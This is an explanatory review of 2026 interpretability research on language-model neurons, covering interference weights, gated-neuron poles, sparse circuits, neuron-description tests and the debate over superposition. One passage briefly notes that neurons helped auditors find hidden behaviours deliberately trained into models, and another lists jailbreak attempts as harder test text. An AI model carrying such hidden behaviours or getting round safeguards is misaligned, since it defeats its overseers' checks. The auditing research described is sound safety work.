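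A toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions has 10,000 virtual weights, of which only 100 connect a feature to its own output. When Olah and colleagues trained two copies from different random starts, these 100 weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights did not match.

Separating the two kinds would be easy if interference weights were always small. The researchers therefore built a harder example, in which 128 features pass through 16 dimensions and the network has to compute a more complicated set of connections. Real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. The researchers did not manage to preserve this pattern in fully trained networks, but they had seen a similar overlap in a language model. Testing every weight individually is impractical at scale, since ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections.

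### Interference weights in a small language model

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson found interference weights in a trained transformer (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). The model had one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They trained a transcoder to replace its mixed neurons. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of rebuilding the activations it receives.

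For example, the model splits the word ACETYLCHOLINE into several tokens and correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse, though other parts of the model usually outweigh it.

This example doesn't depend on the transcoder, because both ends of the connection are tokens. The model has 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million direct connections from input tokens to output tokens. The two matrices that determine them have only about 2.1 million entries, so training can't set each connection independently.

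The model's 2.9 million parameters expand to about 331 million virtual weights, including those for transcoder features, attention and positions. Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predicted probabilities. Helpfulness measures how much the loss rises when they remove it, and is negative for a harmful weight. They then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective.

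| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.07 nats means the probability the model gives to the correct token falls by about 7% on average. Performance was much worse when the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, which is roughly the number of parameters in the original model.

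The effectiveness scores varied over about ten orders of magnitude, also with no gap between useful and useless weights. The most effective weights were helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed in the middle of the range.

Much of the remaining work would come from weights that help the model, not from interference. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% reduced the loss on average, which would correspond to about 158 million weights in the whole model. Many of these estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but tens of percent of the sampled weights clearly reduced the loss. About 2.4% of the weights provided 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% provided 99%. Even the 2.4% would amount to about 8 million weights in the whole model, nearly three times its number of original parameters. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so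 they could change if many weights were removed together.

Readable units at both ends of a connection therefore don't make a network easy to explain, if effort is measured by the number of connections someone has to examine. Some of the transcoder's features were still polysemantic, and the attention heads probably were too, so a better choice of units might reduce that number. Turner and colleagues suspect that grouping tokens by language or part of speech, for example, could replace many separate connections with a few general ones. They studied one model at one width, so their single measurement doesn't show how this effort changes with overlap.

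## 2026: new measurements of single neurons in language models

Turner and colleagues replaced their small model's neurons because the neurons were mixed. At the start of 2026, the usual view was still that neurons in language models are mixed. In January, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) described widespread polysemanticity as a fundamental obstacle to interpreting single neurons. Over the rest of the year, other researchers studied neurons in models thousands of times larger than Turner's and reported far better results than the 2023 scores. Their results are hard to compare because each study tested a different aspect of readability.

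### Gated neurons have two poles

A neuron in the classic MLP layer has one list of input weights. Llama, Gemma, OLMo and many other recent models use gated neurons, which have two. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain how they work. In the version called SwiGLU, a neuron's activation is

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x),

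where x is the residual-stream vector after rescaling. The neuron then adds a × w_out to the residual stream. Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth relative of the ReLU. It is close to z when z is large and positive, close to 0 when z is large and negative, and slightly below 0 in between.

| Gate input, w_gate · x | Second input, w_in · x | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
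| 4 | 2 | 7.9 | Adds w_out strongly |
| 4 | −2 | −7.9 | Subtracts w_out strongly |
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 | Subtracts w_out weakly |
| −4 | 2 | −0.1 | Almost none |

A gated neuron usually fires strongly only when its gate input is well above zero. The sign of its second input then determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add its output vector.

Researchers call a neuron's positive and negative activations its two poles and read them separately. The poles respond to different inputs, since w_in · x is positive for one and negative for the other, and they have opposite effects on the model. Pooling the strongest activations from both would make a neuron with one clear meaning at each pole look as if it had two unrelated meanings. The labels "positive" and "negative" are arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the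 neuron's effect unchanged.

Gating also lets a neuron respond to a combination of two conditions. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron whose gate detects that a verb should come next, while its second input detects the word "review". The neuron fires strongly only if a verb is expected, and then strengthens or weakens the prediction of "review". They also compared the weight vectors of neurons in 12 models and found many neurons whose two input vectors were almost perpendicular but seemed to represent the same concept, which they call double checking. A neuron that needs two kinds of evidence for one concept should respond to fewer irrelevant inputs, which might make it easier to read.

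*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) examined the weak activations that a smooth activation function produces when its input is below zero, which many earlier analyses had treated as uninformative. Setting only the negative values to zero in a small set of neurons with unusual activation patterns sharply reduced performance on grammar tests. The same change to a much larger number of ordinary neurons had little effect on grammar. A study that examines only strong activations could therefore miss what the unusual neurons do.

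### A grammar circuit of about 200 neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a model needs for subject-verb agreement, a simple behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence beginnings, such as "The parents", and measured how much higher it scored the correct verb, "are", than the incorrect one, "is". Some sentences had a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each of the four kinds of sentence had 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs.

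For each kind, the researchers estimated how much every neuron contributed to the preference and kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit. They replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. Faithfulness is the share of the original preference that remains, measured from a baseline in which every neuron has its average activation. If the full model prefers "are" by 5, the baseline by 1 and the circuit by 4.6, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. The opposite test removes the circuit and keeps everything else. If the preference falls to 1.2, the remaining share is (1.2 − 1)/4 = 0.05, so the rest of the model contributes little.

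In a model with about 459,000 neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. The figure of 200 counts the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. Circuits made of SAE features needed about as many units. Arora and colleagues identified two reasons why SAEs had seemed far better in earlier comparisons.

Earlier studies compared SAE features with the entries of an MLP layer's output vector, which the matrix W₂ produces by mixing the neurons' activations. The space of these vectors has no privileged basis, and circuits built from their entries were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons themselves.

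The second change was the method for estimating contributions. The standard method averages gradients over a series of inputs or activations between two cases, and it can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplication for a given input. A neuron's score is then the change in its activation between "The parents" and "The parent", multiplied by how much a small change in that activation affects the model's preference. This closed the remaining gap with SAEs. The researchers used the simplified model only to choose the neurons, and tested the circuits in the original model. In two Gemma models, neurons were again competitive with SAEs.

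These results show that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for this task, but not that they are as readable, because the test's score doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain what the 200 neurons respond to. The connections between neurons were far from sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 connections to keep more than 80% of the model's preference. As in Turner and colleagues' small model, someone would have to explain more things than the number of units suggests.

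In a second experiment, the same researchers did look at what neurons meant, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to identify the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. For this question, the researchers found 257 neurons with high scores and used existing automatic descriptions to pick out 23 with especially meaningful labels. These 23 fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Each neuron's label included a plus or minus sign to show which pole was active.

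They then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's answer in the way the label suggested. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state.

This is strong evidence about the chosen neurons, because their labels predicted the effects of changing them, but it doesn't show that the other 234 were equally clear. Some labels also fit loosely. For example, one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

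### Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but more of them

A circuit for one task can leave out everything else the model does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire measured how many neurons a model needs for its predictions in general. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A loss of 2 nats, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the probability given to the correct token would fall by about 6% on average.

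In each layer, the experiment kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts. It also kept every neuron in the model's shared expert, which processes every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), researchers writing as inneratom-ai included the shared expert in the count and found that Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When they ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same increase in loss.

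The researchers then applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense and six mixture-of-experts. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rose.

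| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models are therefore easier to explain if difficulty is measured by the share of neurons that matter on a given token, but harder if it is measured by their number. This bears on the conjecture about overlap, because Liu, Liu and Gore found that overlap between token directions shrinks as models widen. If the same holds within these families, overlap falls while the number of neurons needed per token rises. That would count against overlap as the main influence on this number, although larger models also differ in many other ways.

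Part of the increase may come from setting the limit at 2.9% of each model's loss. Larger models usually have lower losses, so their limits are stricter. The limit would be about 0.10 nats for a model with a loss of 3.5, but 0.07 for one with a loss of 2.5. The larger model might therefore have to keep more neurons just to stay within its limit.

Expert routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. inneratom-ai measured selectivity by checking whether a neuron's strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens. Neurons in experts scored unusually well, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. Suppose an expert receives only the names of months, and one of its neurons would fire on any capitalised word. That neuron would look like a month detector because all its observed activations would be on months.

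To test this, the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router, which suggests much of the apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens. They did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives. Even where the explanation holds, the neuron's label is not exactly wrong, because it describes the router and the neuron together, and the model never uses the neuron on tokens the router sends elsewhere.

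### One main job at each pole

Neither kind of sparsity shows what a neuron does when it fires. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, Cammarata estimated how many neurons have a single understandable role. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with trillions of parameters.

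The 90% figure refers to poles, so the share of neurons with a single job could be lower. If a neuron's two poles were independent and both fired strongly, 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and in many of those the two jobs would differ. Reading poles separately is reasonable given how gated neurons work, but a pole is a narrower unit than the whole neurons that earlier studies scored.

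Whether related topics count as one job matters even more. One neuron activates strongly on the *Titanic* and more weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. An auditor could count this as one job with offshoots or as several jobs. Cammarata notes that the percentage depends on this choice, on the layer, and on the audit's cutoff for ignoring weak activations. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, considering only strong activations. This standard is more lenient than having one main job, because a neuron with several related jobs also meets it.

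The tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Some activations of the *Titanic* neuron seemed unrelated to ships until Cammarata noticed that the next word was often "boat". The automatic tool hadn't detected the connection because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata regards the percentages as a rough guide and included them partly because early readers wanted a number. In late November, inneratom-ai announced a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

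Tigges and colleagues tried to define "one job" more precisely by how the rest of the network uses a neuron. For each of a neuron's important activations, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped similar small circuits into what they call modes. Two passages with nothing obvious in common belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all their effect. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado". The two words share an ending, and the conjoined neurons in CLIP also joined names with similar spellings.

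This standard depends less on whether a person sees a common theme, but it differs from the usual definition of a monosemantic neuron because a neuron that responds to several topics can have one mode. The results mainly concern strong activations. Neurons had most of their effect when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and the researchers could describe these activations more precisely than weaker ones. They conclude that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions, but acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

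### Can a description predict the neuron?

A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts activations that weren't used to write it. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. A separate model then had to predict each neuron's behaviour in several ways from the description alone.

In the simplest test, the model judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. Random text is an easy comparison, so a high score shows that the description covers the right general subject, but the description may not be exact. For example, if a neuron fires only on Colorado and its description says "American states", the description would separate passages about Colorado from random ones well, but it would wrongly predict that the neuron fires on passages about Utah.

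In the second, harder test, the researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then replaced the missing activations with values that the judge model had predicted token by token from the description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible replacement could reduce it by 0.08, the simulated activations would reduce it by about 0.058, or 58% of the total damage. The 73% is therefore measured against the best possible replacement, and doesn't mean that the descriptions explain 73% of everything the neurons do.

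This test is more informative than the correlation score that Bills and colleagues used in 2023, because it gives more weight to errors that affect the model. A description can do well despite missing many weak, unimportant activations, but not if it misses a few important ones. A neuron could therefore do well on this test and badly on one that compares predicted and actual activations across all text.

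In a third test, a model used the descriptions to write new text that made the neurons fire more strongly than any passage in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only happened to fit the collected examples would be unlikely to produce such text.

### The "John" neuron and what neurons write

All these descriptions are based at least partly on the text that makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which was part of Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked instead what the neuron contributes to the model's output. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so its output might have a clear meaning even if its inputs look unrelated.

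To read these output vectors, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced in July. It estimates how a change in the middle of the network would typically affect the next token:

1. Calculate how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would change the vector at the final layer. The answer is a matrix called a Jacobian.
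2. Average this matrix over many positions in many texts to get a single matrix J for the layer.
3. Multiply a neuron's output vector w by J, then by the model's output matrix U. The result, UJw, is a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary.

A positive activation makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely, and a negative activation makes the lowest-scoring tokens more likely. Suppose w has a score of −3 for "John" and 0.2 for "Mary". If the activation is −4, the neuron contributes −4 × −3 = 12 to "John" and −4 × 0.2 = −0.8 to "Mary". Someone who looked only at positive activations would conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

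Shone and Dunlap's main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It fires when the model has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Its gate is open only for negative activations, so it always has this effect by subtracting its output vector. A list of the inputs alone would make it look like a typical polysemantic neuron, with one meaning about computer security and another about the Bible. The existing automatic description, based on when the neuron fires, doesn't mention John.

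In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Avoiding this is a much weaker requirement than responding to only one concept. The John neuron meets the weaker requirement because "John" counts as one concept on the output side, even though the program and the evangelist share only a name. The same neuron could fail a definition of monosemanticity based on what a neuron responds to. The result shows that a neuron's *effect* usually has one theme, but many neurons could still respond to several kinds of input.

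The lens expresses every effect as a list of tokens, so it suits concepts that have words better than effects such as changing which positions later attention layers attend to. It also averages over many contexts, although a vector's effect can differ between them. In an October update to the method in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a matrix for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

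Shone and Dunlap tested two other common objections to interpreting single neurons. The first is that each layer might represent concepts in its own way, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. They found that making a model get a fact wrong does usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Explaining one fact may therefore take a lot of work, even if each neuron is easy to read.

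A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether the readings are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by the passages that activated them most strongly, their descriptions and their J-lens readings, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Because the researchers chose neurons that suited each task, these results show that a search can find readable, useful neurons, but not that a typical neuron is equally useful.

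### Several definitions of "readable"

The studies gave favourable results on different questions, so their percentages can't be combined into a single estimate of how many neurons are readable.

| Study | What it counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | A few neurons reproduce one behaviour | About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement |
| Tigges and colleagues, removal test | A model keeps its general performance with few active neurons | Loss rises by 2.9% with 7.8% of expert neurons |
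| inneratom-ai | The same, with all the neurons in a model included | 21.5–37.9% of neurons in Gemma 3 |
| Cammarata | Activations at one pole have one main job | About 90% of poles |
| Tigges and colleagues, detection test | A description separates passages where the neuron fires from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Tigges and colleagues, simulation test | Activations predicted from a description can replace strong real ones | 73% of the restorable damage |
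| Shone and Dunlap | A neuron does not add two unrelated concepts at once | About 99% or more of sampled cases |

The tests in the first three rows don't require anyone to understand what a neuron means. A network whose neurons each had several unrelated meanings could pass them, as long as only a few neurons mattered at a time. The last four tests concern meaning, but a neuron can pass one and fail another, as the John neuron does. None of the tests measures how much feature directions overlap, so we can't use these numbers to determine how much superposition a model contains.

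The new measurements also provide little evidence about how much of the improvement since 2023 comes from the models and how much from the methods. The newer models are larger and use gated neurons, and some have expert layers. The newer studies interpret each neuron's positive and negative poles separately, give more weight to strong activations, and use much better AI systems to write the neuron descriptions. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating and expert layers may have made neurons sparser, but they did not compare models that differed only in those respects.

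### The choice of text

All these measurements also depend on a sample of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters (a pseudonym) argues that this dependence matters more than the headline percentages. One purpose of interpretability is to predict what a model will do in new situations, so success on familiar text may have limited value. The author suggests that an explanation of the model's internals should predict its behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

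The post asks which texts Goodfire used and lists several kinds that would make a harder test:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words and phrases
- rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that training has given special emphasis
- malicious prompts and attempts to get around a model's safeguards

The paper reports no experiments, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but does not show that neurons become unreadable on such text. Some earlier evidence supports the general concern. As Shone and Dunlap note, Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations of a neuron changed with the dataset.

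A large sample could still mislead. If a neuron's main meaning occurs once in every thousand tokens and a second meaning occurs once in every million, a collection of 10 billion tokens contains about 10 million examples of the first and 10,000 of the second. Those 10,000 are plenty for someone who knows what to look for, but a random sample of 1,000 activations would include only about one of them. In a collection of text about a different subject, the rare meaning could be the main one.

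Tigges and colleagues' test on new text partly answers this objection, because it shows that the descriptions work outside the original collection. But a model wrote that text to match the descriptions, so the test can't reveal a meaning that a description leaves out. Finding such a meaning would require running the neuron on kinds of text that its description doesn't suggest.

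## October to December 2026: was superposition the right explanation of mixed neurons?

The favourable measurements of 2026 did not explain why some neurons are still mixed, or why so many had looked mixed before. The usual explanation since 2020 had been superposition. In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, rejected that explanation for InceptionV1, the image model that had inspired it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* instead proposes, as a working hypothesis, that the deep layers of the original network trained badly and their neurons spread from one concept into neighbouring ones.

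The reason neurons are mixed affects how researchers should study a network. If a network combines features only because they don't interfere, many combinations work almost equally well, so researchers can infer little about a neuron's other meanings from one of them. They would then have to separate the features first, for example with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If a neuron's meanings are related, they can study the neuron directly.

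### Nothing reads the car pattern

The circuit in *Zoom In* has a car neuron whose output goes mostly to dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found it in 2019, thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. This storage is useful only if some later neuron recovers the feature.

Cammarata now says that in InceptionV1 "nothing reads that combination". The essay describes the circuit as ordinary generalisation and composition, in which later neurons build their own features partly from the car neuron's output.

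Without a reader, the circuit no longer supports superposition. It is only weak evidence against superposition elsewhere, because it is a tiny part of one network and a reader several layers later would be easy to miss. The same evidence is missing for the "social security" neurons, because *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* did not find a later neuron that reads them together.

Cammarata also reinterprets the neuron that responds to cats and cars as a detector of a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. *Zoom In* had rejected a shared feature because images optimised to activate the neuron showed recognisable cats and cars. Both could be right if the neuron first detected a V shape and later came to respond to the whole objects. Simple drawings of V shapes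 and photographs of cats and cars with no V shape in view would help to test this.

### The same size and data, but a different architecture

The essay's strongest evidence is an experiment on InceptionV1, a network in which researchers had at first found almost none of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

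A shortage of neurons therefore can't fully explain the mixed neurons in the original network, since the new network was no larger. Cammarata blames architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow", and weak interpretability tools that made those layers look even worse. The result fits the toy experiments by Jermyn and colleagues, in which networks of the same size reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons.

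However, a layer that has to represent many more features than it has neurons would test the superposition hypothesis better than the last layer does. The last layer has 1,024 neurons, and the network sorts photographs into about 1,000 classes, so almost every class could have its own neuron in a well-trained network. Even someone who believes in superposition might therefore expect little mixing there. The percentage also depends on what Cammarata counts as easy to interpret.

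### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what the essay calls recursive generalisation: as a neuron learns, it adds meanings related to those it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense in sequence, but "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings.

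The idea first appeared in a little-noticed part of the 2021 study of CLIP. Cammarata had not then watched neurons develop during training. Cammarata has since retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still produces messy deep layers, and followed the least readable neurons. These neurons spread into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

This differs from the toy models, where sharing works best between features that rarely appear together, whether or not they are otherwise related. "Diy" and "do it yourself" mean the same thing and often appear in the same text, so combining them would be a poor choice if the only aim were to avoid interference.

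Recursive generalisation would be hard to disprove if researchers could choose the connecting steps afterwards, because almost any two ideas have something in common. A reader could probably connect cars to dogs through travel, for example. Saved copies of the network from different points in training make the claim testable. If the claim is true, the intermediate meaning has to appear before the final one, and people who know only the neuron's early meanings should be able to predict its later ones better than chance.

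Even a clear sequence wouldn't rule out superposition, because recursive generalisation describes how a neuron acquires its meanings, while superposition concerns whether the network can still separate them. Both accounts could be correct if later neurons recovered "iy" and "do it yourself" separately by comparing this neuron with others.

### Coarse concepts and what counts as a feature

The two accounts make different predictions about small networks. If networks use superposition because they run out of neurons, unrelated concepts should share neurons more often in smaller networks. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. One neuron covered many kinds of car in the smaller networks, while separate neurons covered specific kinds in the larger ones.

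Readable neurons of this kind can still coexist with overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for "car" and one for "open top", and each image shows a single object.

| Object | Car neuron | Open-top neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Saloon car | 1 | 0 |
| Rowing boat | 0 | 1 |
| Convertible | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons are easy to interpret, and a later layer can identify all three objects. The convertible's direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the other two directions. If "convertible" is a feature in its own right, the layer represents three features in two dimensions, which is superposition. If it is a combination of "car" and "open top", there are only two features, and each has its own neuron.

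A small classifier with fewer neurons than classes must give some classes overlapping directions, even if every neuron stands for a clear, coarse concept. The size experiment is therefore better evidence against the claim that neurons mix unrelated concepts than against superposition in general.

### Early objections to the essay

Outside researchers disagreed about how much the essay had shown. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of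 the field.

Hilton's objection is mostly about how much of a model we can explain, rather than why its neurons are mixed. Cammarata could be right about the cause even if the remaining work is enormous. Cammarata said the findings weren't a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. If features are in superposition, some of the important information will be in those combinations, so studies of single neurons could miss it.

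### Superposition outside the neurons

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 27 November 2026) argued more narrowly that transformers use something like superposition, storing extra features in almost perpendicular directions, in the residual stream but not among their MLP neurons. The claim is about well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

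There are four reasons:

1. **Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise.** Linsefors had built toy models of computation in superposition, so this reason draws on experiments as well as argument.
2. **The residual stream has a greater need for compression.** This is an argument from how transformers work.
3. **Correcting the errors would probably not be worth the cost.** This is a judgement about how efficiently a network can use its neurons.
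4. **A decomposition found fewer parts than neurons.** VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire, splits a language model's weights into subcomponents. The number still in use in the MLP layers was smaller than the number of MLP neurons. This is the only one of the four that directly reports a measurement of a trained language model.

An invented example shows why noise could become a problem. Suppose that the residual stream has 1,000 dimensions, feature directions are random, and 50 features are active at value 1. The typical error in reading an absent feature is then about √(50/1,000), or 0.22. If neurons respond only to readings above 0.5, about 130 of 10,000 absent features will still seem active. If superposition among the MLP neurons adds the same amount of noise again, the typical error rises to 0.32 and the number of false readings to about 570. A real network could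 reduce these errors with higher cutoffs or better-than-random directions, so the example doesn't show that superposition in both the residual stream and the MLP neurons is impossible.

The second reason can be checked against Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons that all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Even if every neuron had a single meaning, their output vectors would outnumber the dimensions by 112 to 1, so many would have to overlap. Some neurons may write the same thing, which would reduce the number of distinct features, but the stream would still have to be far more crowded than any single MLP layer, which has 14,336 neurons. The interference weights that Turner and colleagues found also come from passing many features through the residual stream.

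The VPD count supports the claim only if the method finds every distinct function the MLP layers perform. A method that misses rare functions, or merges several into one, will undercount them. Spare neurons would also be consistent with Linsefors's caveat that a network with enough capacity doesn't need superposition, so the count may not test the claim for a network at full capacity. The count also can't show whether the subcomponents line up with single neurons.

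Linsefors and Cammarata could both be right. A researcher could study neurons directly, as Cammarata recommends, and still need to deal with overlap when working out how neurons in different layers affect one another.

### Missing curve detectors

Some evidence from InceptionV1 still favours superposition. The curve detectors described in *Zoom In* cover many orientations but leave gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the network's first five main layers and found features that responded to curves at several of the missing orientations. No single neuron responded to curves at those orientations, so studying neurons one at a time would have missed these features.

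Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the feature for both was an error, so she trained two more SAEs with stronger penalties on feature activations. As the penalty increased, this feature weakened and the two single-orientation features strengthened, as we would expect if the neuron combined two separate features.

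Neither result settles whether superposition was the right explanation. An SAE can create an in-between curve detector by combining neighbouring ones. If a curve at 30 degrees weakly activates neurons tuned to 0 and 60 degrees, the SAE can assign the combination (0.71, 0.71) its own feature, although the two neurons already represent the orientation. For the double-curve neuron, the answer changed with the penalty, which the researcher chooses. Gorton did not show in either case that a later neuron reads the separated features. She described the work as a very early report that relied on examples.

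Another of her examples fits Cammarata's account better. One neuron responded to boundaries, and more strongly when there was fur on one side. The SAE split it into two closely related detectors, one for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur. The double-curve neuron is harder to explain that way, since its two orientations are so different. It is also in an early layer, so the problems Cammarata found in the deep layers don't explain it.

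### More facts than neurons

Language models can store more facts than they have neurons, so some neurons must help store more than one fact. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that earlier experiments found models storing F facts in a number of parameters roughly proportional to F log F, which is close to the theoretical optimum. They show how to calculate, without any training, the weights of an MLP that reaches this rate, and they show that a transformer can use this MLP to recall facts. They explain the MLP as a Hebbian memory, which stores associations by adding them together in the same weights.

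The limit therefore depends on the number of weights rather than the number of neurons. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights. A fact whose answer is one of a million possibilities takes about 20 bits to store, so if each weight could hold one bit, a neuron's weights could store about 600 facts. A model that used its weights this efficiently couldn't give each fact its own neuron.

The shared neurons might still be readable. The "John" neuron found by Shone and Dunlap helps the model recall several facts because their answers contain the same name. A model could also combine neurons with broad meanings, such as "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport", to reach the answer "basketball". Linsefors likewise doesn't think a model needs superposition among its neurons to store a large number of facts.

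*Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* shows how a network could share neurons in a far less readable way. The network has to recognise the names of famous people, such as Babe Ruth, but reject mixed-up names such as Peyton Ruth. Each famous person has a three-digit binary code, which applies to both their first and last names. For each digit, one neuron fires if both names have a 1, and another fires if both have a 0. The network adds the activations and subtracts 2.5.

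| Name | Matching digits | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 3 | 0.5 | Famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 2 | −0.5 | Not famous |
| Babe Jordan | 0 | −2.5 | Not famous |

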